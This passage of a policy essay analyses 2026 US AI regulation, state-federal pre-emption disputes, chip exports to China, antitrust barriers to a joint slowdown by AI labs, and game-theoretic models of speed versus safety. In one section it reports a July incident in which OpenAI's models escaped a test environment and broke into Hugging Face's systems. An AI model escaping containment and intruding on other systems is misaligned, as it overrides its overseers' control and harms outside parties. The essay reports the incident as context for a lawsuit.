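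He bases his argument about the cost of rules partly on research into environmental regulation, which has mostly found small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is suggestive at best for AI, where a compulsory test before release could directly delay a product. His argument about security is stronger. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon with a model's help, whichever country has the best model. A government that drops such checks to move faster loses protection it would need even if it won the AI race.

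Abiri finds a narrower version of the sacrifice in China. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He admits that this evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate then rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). Evidently, even senators who believed there was a race did not think it required the moratorium. A second attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

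Meanwhile, states passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law.

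After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, tied American dominance in AI to a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that he said at the signing, "There's only going to be one winner here." The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating a task force does not displace any state law.

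The first big case was in Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The administration had cited the race with China to justify its campaign, but this suit concerned one of the main disputes in American domestic politics.

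Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace it, although legislators had already postponed it once.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in Congress. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build models, but could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's definitions of a large developer and a catastrophic risk closely match those in California's law.

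The push for pre-emption has since weakened. At the end of November 2026, it still rested on the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, to set a minimum standard that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

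### California against OpenAI

California has more money at stake in AI than any other state. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI on 16 November.

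The case concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls its conduct a public nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order monitoring and secure testing environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is at its earliest stage.

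This counts against treating the United States as a single actor whose concern for survival settles its AI policy. Waltz could fairly say that it does not contradict him, because California does not have to defend itself against China. Bonta also blamed a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, a complaint about commerce that has little to do with rivalry between states.

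OpenAI has changed its position too. In March 2025 it warned Washington that state rules could weaken the country. On 20 October 2026 it told Newsom that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six days earlier, eight states had filed coordinated lawsuits accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. The lawsuits gave the company good domestic reasons to look cooperative.

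### Chips for Chinese buyers

Commerce sometimes outranks security in US policy, even for advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Of those approved, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

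*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals are evidence of what officials were willing to allow, but they reveal little about what China received.

Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials came to see a strategic case for controlled sales, which they thought could slow China's drive to make its own chips as long as Nvidia's newest designs stayed off limits. A former congressman makes a similar case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to restrict exports of commercial satellites and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026,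 up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. American controls may not have caused that rise, because Chinese regulators were also considering making companies buy domestic chips.

Other people concerned with security reached the opposite conclusion. A bill from Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would let Congress block such sales. He dismissed criticism of it as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

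Either policy could serve the state's survival, so realism cannot settle this dispute and explains neither policy very well. The details suggest that commercial interests mattered a good deal. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government also took a 25 per cent charge on each chip, which raises revenue but does not make the chip less useful to an army.

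Policy tightened again in November 2026, after *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already suspected of helping China to obtain restricted chips. Beijing calls the espionage claims unfounded. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules against getting round the controls by having foreign factories make advanced chips to Chinese designs or by renting computing power in data centres abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

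Congress may go further. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, which the White House had helped revise but had not endorsed by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A revised proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. Nvidia's earlier lobbying and this scandal were both domestic, and chip policy changed with them much more visibly than with any shift in China's capabilities. The argument each time was about rivalry, which is broadly what Putnam's model would predict.

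The midterm elections of 3 November will probably push policy further in the same direction. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take over in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The incoming leaders want tighter chip controls, and Trahan is making the main House bill on AI safety stricter. Pursuing both does not fit the Regulation Sacrifice, which treats safety rules as something the country must forgo while it competes with China. Few members, however, are questioning the competition itself. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

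## How sovereign states and private AI companies differ

The federal government and California disagree about AI rules, but both have legal authority over the companies that build AI models. Nobody has comparable authority over the United States and China. If a government is willing, it can therefore hold a company's rivals to a slowdown, whereas sovereign states have to rely on each other to keep to one.

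| | Sovereign states | Private AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Make and enforce it | Must obey it, but can lobby and sue |
| Force | Police and armed forces | No lawful force of their own |
| Aims | Survival, power and the wishes of influential groups at home | Profit and a stated mission |
| Accountability | Voters, legislatures and courts, or a ruling party | Investors, boards, customers and regulators |
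| Liability | Narrow, since a state can usually refuse to be sued | Damages, fines and court orders |
| Technical knowledge | A few specialist bodies | Most of the people who train frontier models |
| Models and computing power | Can restrict chips, exports and access | Own the models, and own or rent the data centres |
| Binding promises | Treaties, with no court that can compel obedience | Contracts that courts enforce, if the terms are lawful |

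A company's aims are harder to identify than the table suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", and that Anthropic has tried to make companies compete on safety. The media scholar Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that those concerns did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. The same piece quotes Amodei's announcement in late November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If that is accurate, a stated mission can affect a costly decision, though a delay that improves security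 may also protect the business.

The US government is harder to sue than a private AI company. California can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the federal government can be sued for damages only where Congress has consented, and Congress has kept the government immune for most policy judgments. If a federal order made a model less safe, people harmed by the model would struggle to get compensation from the government.

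States and AI companies both find it hard to make safety promises that others can rely on. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A rival would find that commitment very hard to enforce in court. States can sign treaties, but they can also withdraw from them, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

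### A race with and without an enforcer

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

The following game uses invented numbers for illustration. Two players each choose to slow down or race. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same payoffs.

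| Player's own choice | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race and pay a fine of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without a fine, a player who races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

If the players are instead companies under one government, the government can impose a fine of 2 on any company that races. A company's payoff is then 3 for slowing and 2 for racing if its rival slows, and 1 for slowing and 0 for racing if its rival races. Slowing is the best choice either way, so neither company has to trust the other. Any fine above 1, the gain from racing, is enough if the government always catches offenders. With a fine of 2, it must catch them more than half the time.

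Nobody can fine states, but they can still restrain each other if they play repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose each state slows until the other races, and then races forever. Let *d* be the value a state puts on the next round as a fraction of the value it puts on the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A state that races gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one (*d* ≥ ½).

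Slow detection makes this harder. If a state can race for two rounds before the other notices, it collects 4 twice, and *d* must be at least about 0.71. If the other never notices, no value of *d* is high enough. A bigger prize also raises the required *d*, to 0.875 if the lone racer's payoff increases from 4 to 10. If one victory settled the contest for good, as Aschenbrenner expects, the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate.

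The game between companies and the game between states are connected, because a government that fines its own companies for racing is choosing to slow down against other states. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science advisory council, objects to regulation for this reason, arguing that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026). A government may therefore have the power to stop a race between companies and choose not to use it.

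### What companies cannot do alone

A company can slow down by itself, but Anthropic has said that this would mostly change who is in front. Like states, companies deal with each other repeatedly, so in principle they could copy the states' solution by agreeing to slow down, watching for cheating and retaliating against it, but American competition law makes that risky.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a court might well treat a joint pause as illegal *per se*, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell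 products.

He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest if the companies make a formal commitment. The risk falls in between if each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, since one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating that would make the pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

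Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, and a friendly federal government could not stop those attorneys general from suing.

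AI companies already face litigation over alleged coordination. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google, using both statements as evidence. The consumers claim that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Their evidence looks thin, since executives can publicly endorse the same idea without agreeing to act on it.

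Antitrust lawyers disagree about how far the prohibition goes. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Roger Alford, another former official there, warns that companies could break the law by agreeing not to adopt safety measures. Competition law can therefore also protect safety. In a similar case, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean emissions better than the law required.

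Companies have some lawful options. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that courts would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. An existing statute on joint research offers partial protection. Amodei's first proposal, to place independent evaluators inside each company, requires no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic has committed to it unilaterally. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors stationed in large banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

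AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit, because an agreed slowdown among the leaders could preserve their lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly safety rules would also crush new firms.

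A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a statute are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow down. The fine in the illustrative game represents this kind of law. Such a law could still favour established companies, but Congress would set its terms and could exempt small developers.

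### What states cannot do without companies

A government can forbid companies to train or release a model, but it needs technical knowledge to decide when to do so. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be. The institute thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are about five frontier developers to cover.

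Many people with relevant expertise want the government to acquire more of it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the United States to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

Restraint between states depends on detecting violations, and governments need companies' cooperation most for this. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses these cases to criticise Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers'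 questions.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two countries do not trust each other. Limits on scale should be easier to check than limits on research, since the largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips. But companies control the records of what those chips computed, so inspectors would need access to company systems. A treaty could oblige each government to compel that access, but inspectors would also need the technical expertise to understand what they found.

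### From customer to nationalised project

Governments can get what they need from companies in several ways, which affect safety decisions differently. A government that is only a customer can specify what it buys, and either side can refuse the deal, at least in principle. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses began in this kind of relationship.

A company that partners with the government can give it early access to models and part ownership, as well as a product. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes early talks in which Altman offered a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI if Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta gave up similar stakes. Trump had said in early June that a partnership with AI companies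 would be "a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

Governments can compel a company to provide or withhold something, as happened to Anthropic when it received the export-control letter. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls that order a reminder that governments can command what companies offer voluntarily. It also warns that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just named a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

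State control is greatest in a nationalised project, which the state owns or directs. A government need not buy the AI companies to create one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that it could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training elsewhere.

"Soft nationalisation" means gaining control step by step, through separate legal and financial powers, without taking full ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. The list combines ownership with control, but a state can have one without much of the other. A small non-voting stake gives the state money but little say over a release, whereas the June letter stopped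 two releases although the government owned no part of Anthropic.

Supporters of greater state control make a security argument and a democratic one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that private companies may be unable to protect very powerful AI because they lack a state's intelligence services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that centralising development may be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence. The democratic argument is that a private company should not make decisions that could affect everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this argument to support a partnership between allied governments and companies, which would train frontier models at a single cluster under several decision-makers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize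 Them* goes further, proposing that the companies become national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Even Altman has said that it might be better for a government to build AGI, though he thought this unlikely on the current course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central management in the name of safety or security. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is different. Kalash, who favours limited public stakes, raises a more specific objection about conflicts of interest. He warns that a government could become shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once.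 At Anthropic's reported valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $75 billion, and a regulator that delayed a release might reduce the value of its own government's holding. He recommends a separate fund with limited voting rights.

The illustrative game suggests that a single national project would end the race between domestic companies, but the state would still be racing its foreign rivals. Those rivals might also take the project as proof that the United States was mobilising. Soft nationalisation makes restraint easier to impose but doesn't make a government more likely to want it, so the case for it on safety grounds depends heavily on who holds the new powers and what limits them.

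### How far the contrast holds in China

The line between state and company is less clear in China. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and many private companies contain Communist Party committees. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and a seat on the subsidiary's board. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that the Chinese government used its campaign against internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies, including AI.

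This makes enforcement easier for the government. The leadership could tell Chinese developers to slow down, and a private lawsuit would be unlikely to stop it. It could also tell them to speed up. But in early 2025, Leicht found that the Party was mostly keeping its distance from AI developers rather than using this authority routinely. Chinese companies also compete with each other for customers and engineers, so it would be a mistake to treat them as branches of one state project.

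American companies retain an important protection in courts that do not answer to the president. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon there, whereas Chinese courts work under Party leadership. However, direct control of companies helps China very little in the competition between states, because neither Beijing nor Washington can fine the other.

Foreign observers may not distinguish between a state and its private AI companies. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that the Party newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". At almost the same time, Sacks accused Amodei's company of trying to build a cartel.

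### Whether AI companies now act like sovereigns

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. They set its rules and decide who may take part, often where governments lack the knowledge or reach to do so. One of his examples was that social media companies suspended Donald Trump's accounts while he was still president.

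Frontier developers have since made comparable decisions. Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from general release and chose which organisations could use it to find flaws in important software. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that Amodei is uneasy about how power in the industry became concentrated "overnight" and by accident. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that by restricting Mythos, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, which is that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

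In 2026, the US government used its authority over private AI companies. It made Anthropic withdraw two models and named the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Anthropic sued over the designation, as a company does when it accepts that a state's courts have the final word. The reaction to Amodei's September essay is even stronger evidence that the leading companies are not sovereign over AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Trump rejected a slowdown and his administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, which sovereign companies would not have needed.

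Bremmer's thesis holds up better as a claim about influence. The companies still decide what to build, know the most about how it works and can each slow down without permission. Where the state does not intervene, their decisions are final in practice. Governments outside the United States have even less control because they depend on companies they cannot easily command. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers to demand information and evaluate models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. However, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June on the US government's orders, so their dependence on Anthropic was also dependence on the United States.

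## How rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

Developers usually trade speed against safety through small decisions, such as how many weeks to spend testing a model and whether engineers should work on safeguards or on the next release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice by treating safety as a matter of degree. In the model, teams that could be either companies or states compete to build the first very powerful AI.

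### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk from this AI, which works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

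A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

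- If it overtakes, it wins with safety just under *s* − *D*, so its expected payoff is about *s* − *D*.
- If it holds back, the leader wins safely with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.

Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result and explain this reasoning in one sentence.

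With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams are equally skilled in every row. The leader takes fewer precautions in the lower rows because its rival is willing to take bigger risks to avoid losing.

*D*/*e* is the most caution the leader can risk. If the second team took no precautions at all, even in a race it was going to lose, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5 as well. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, and nobody knows the real ratio. But the model can show which changes make a race more dangerous.

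### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is high, capability mostly determines who wins the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team judges a small cut in safety, *x*, by its average effect. The cut raises its chance of winning by *x*/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the chance of that is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

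With µ = 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone knows everything | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, because they cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race. A team that can see a close rival knows that it might. In every row, the race is also more dangerous with five teams than with two at the same level of enmity. The one exception is at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

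*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states adopting a dangerous military technology. It finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and harder when they learn they are close. Publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese AI models could therefore make a race safer if they showed a wide gap, or more dangerous if they showed a narrow one.

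Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They add that secrecy could help by keeping teams ignorant of each other, but would make trust harder to build.

### What national-security framing changes

Companies can end up in a dangerous race without any foreign enemy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Any effect of national-security framing comes on top of this commercial pressure.

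#### It raises enmity

A company beaten by a domestic competitor loses sales and perhaps its independence, but its staff and investors still benefit from safe AI, so its enmity is probably well below 1. Aschenbrenner claims that the free world's survival is at stake, and on that view a Chinese win is much closer to a disaster. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, sums up the usual defence of racing as "if we don't build it, then they will", which works only if it would be worse for them to build it.

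In the formula *s* = *D*/*e*, however, the enmity belongs to the team that is behind. If an American developer leads and everyone knows it, its safety depends on how much China minds an American win. American talk of a race would then do harm mainly by persuading Chinese leaders that they could not accept losing. Aschenbrenner's forecast that the winner could disarm its rival gives them a reason to think so. When teams are unsure who is ahead, each team's own enmity directly affects its safety, as in *s* = µ/(*en*). Real developers have only a rough idea of where they stand, so both sides' attitudes probably matter.

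Enmity also depends on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be. Suppose it values its own win at 100, a rival's safe win at 50 and a disaster at 0. The rival's win is 50 points worse than its own, which is half the range between the best and worst outcomes, so *e* is 0.5. If scientists persuade the government that a disaster would be much worse, at −400, the same 50 points are a tenth of the range and *e* falls to 0.1. A leader facing such a rival could choose complete safety with a lead of 0.2. Warnings about losing control of AI and warnings about a foreign rival can both count as security claims, but in this model they have opposite effects on safety.

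#### It adds a rival whom domestic law cannot bind

Suppose one American company leads another by 0.02 and enmity is 0.5. Without regulation, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.04 without risking its lead. If there were no foreign competitors, a law could require both companies to meet a much higher standard, and neither would lose its place.

The race could also include a Chinese developer 0.2 behind the leader, again with an enmity of 0.5. American law could then require a safety level of up to 0.4 before the Chinese developer gained anything by reducing safety to overtake. If the law required 0.8, the Chinese developer could win with a safety level just under 0.6.

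David Sacks's objection that regulation would handicap the United States therefore holds in this example only for rules stricter than 0.4. A rule of 0.4 would raise safety tenfold, and the country would keep its lead. The stricter rule would reduce the chance of disaster further, from 60 to about 40 per cent, but few governments would let a rival win in exchange for that reduction.

#### It changes beliefs about the lead

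A leader that believes its lead is 0.1 when it is really 0.2 will halve its precautions, just as it would if its rival's enmity had doubled. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. As a result, two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A company or agency that wants more money or fewer rules can therefore exaggerate how close China is with little risk of being contradicted.

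Security framing does not always make the lead look small. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is "leading China, and all others". The first implies high enmity, which calls for speed. The second implies a lead that leaves room for more caution, yet Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Either he did not think the lead was large enough, or he was not weighing speed against safety in the way the model assumes.

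### When both states would suffer the disaster

Newer models of international races disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would stop governments from racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that it can in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Tan (2025) writes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that Abraham, Kavner and Moon show that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

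Tan himself reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, two states are already racing, and each decides when to deploy AGI. If a deployed AGI fails, everyone suffers, including a state that waited. Each state therefore faces the same harm from a disaster whether it deploys or waits, and chooses based on the benefit of being first. As a result, both deploy early even if the expected result is negative for each of them. A worse disaster only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy early despite a negative expected result. Tan also argues that smaller accidents would not deter them, because the benefit of being first would remain.

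Tan's argument depends on the assumption that waiting does not make a disaster less likely. That would be roughly true if the rival were certain to deploy an equally dangerous system at about the same time. It is false if a state can make the winning system safer by taking precautions with its own, or if the rival would also wait. The assumption seems natural when China is described as already racing as fast as it can, but China's policy documents and its handling of computing power do not yet fit that description.

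Tan proposes that developers be privately liable for unsafe deployment and that the winner's gains be shared. A court could impose liability on companies, but nobody could easily impose it on a state, so between governments his proposal depends mostly on sharing the gains.

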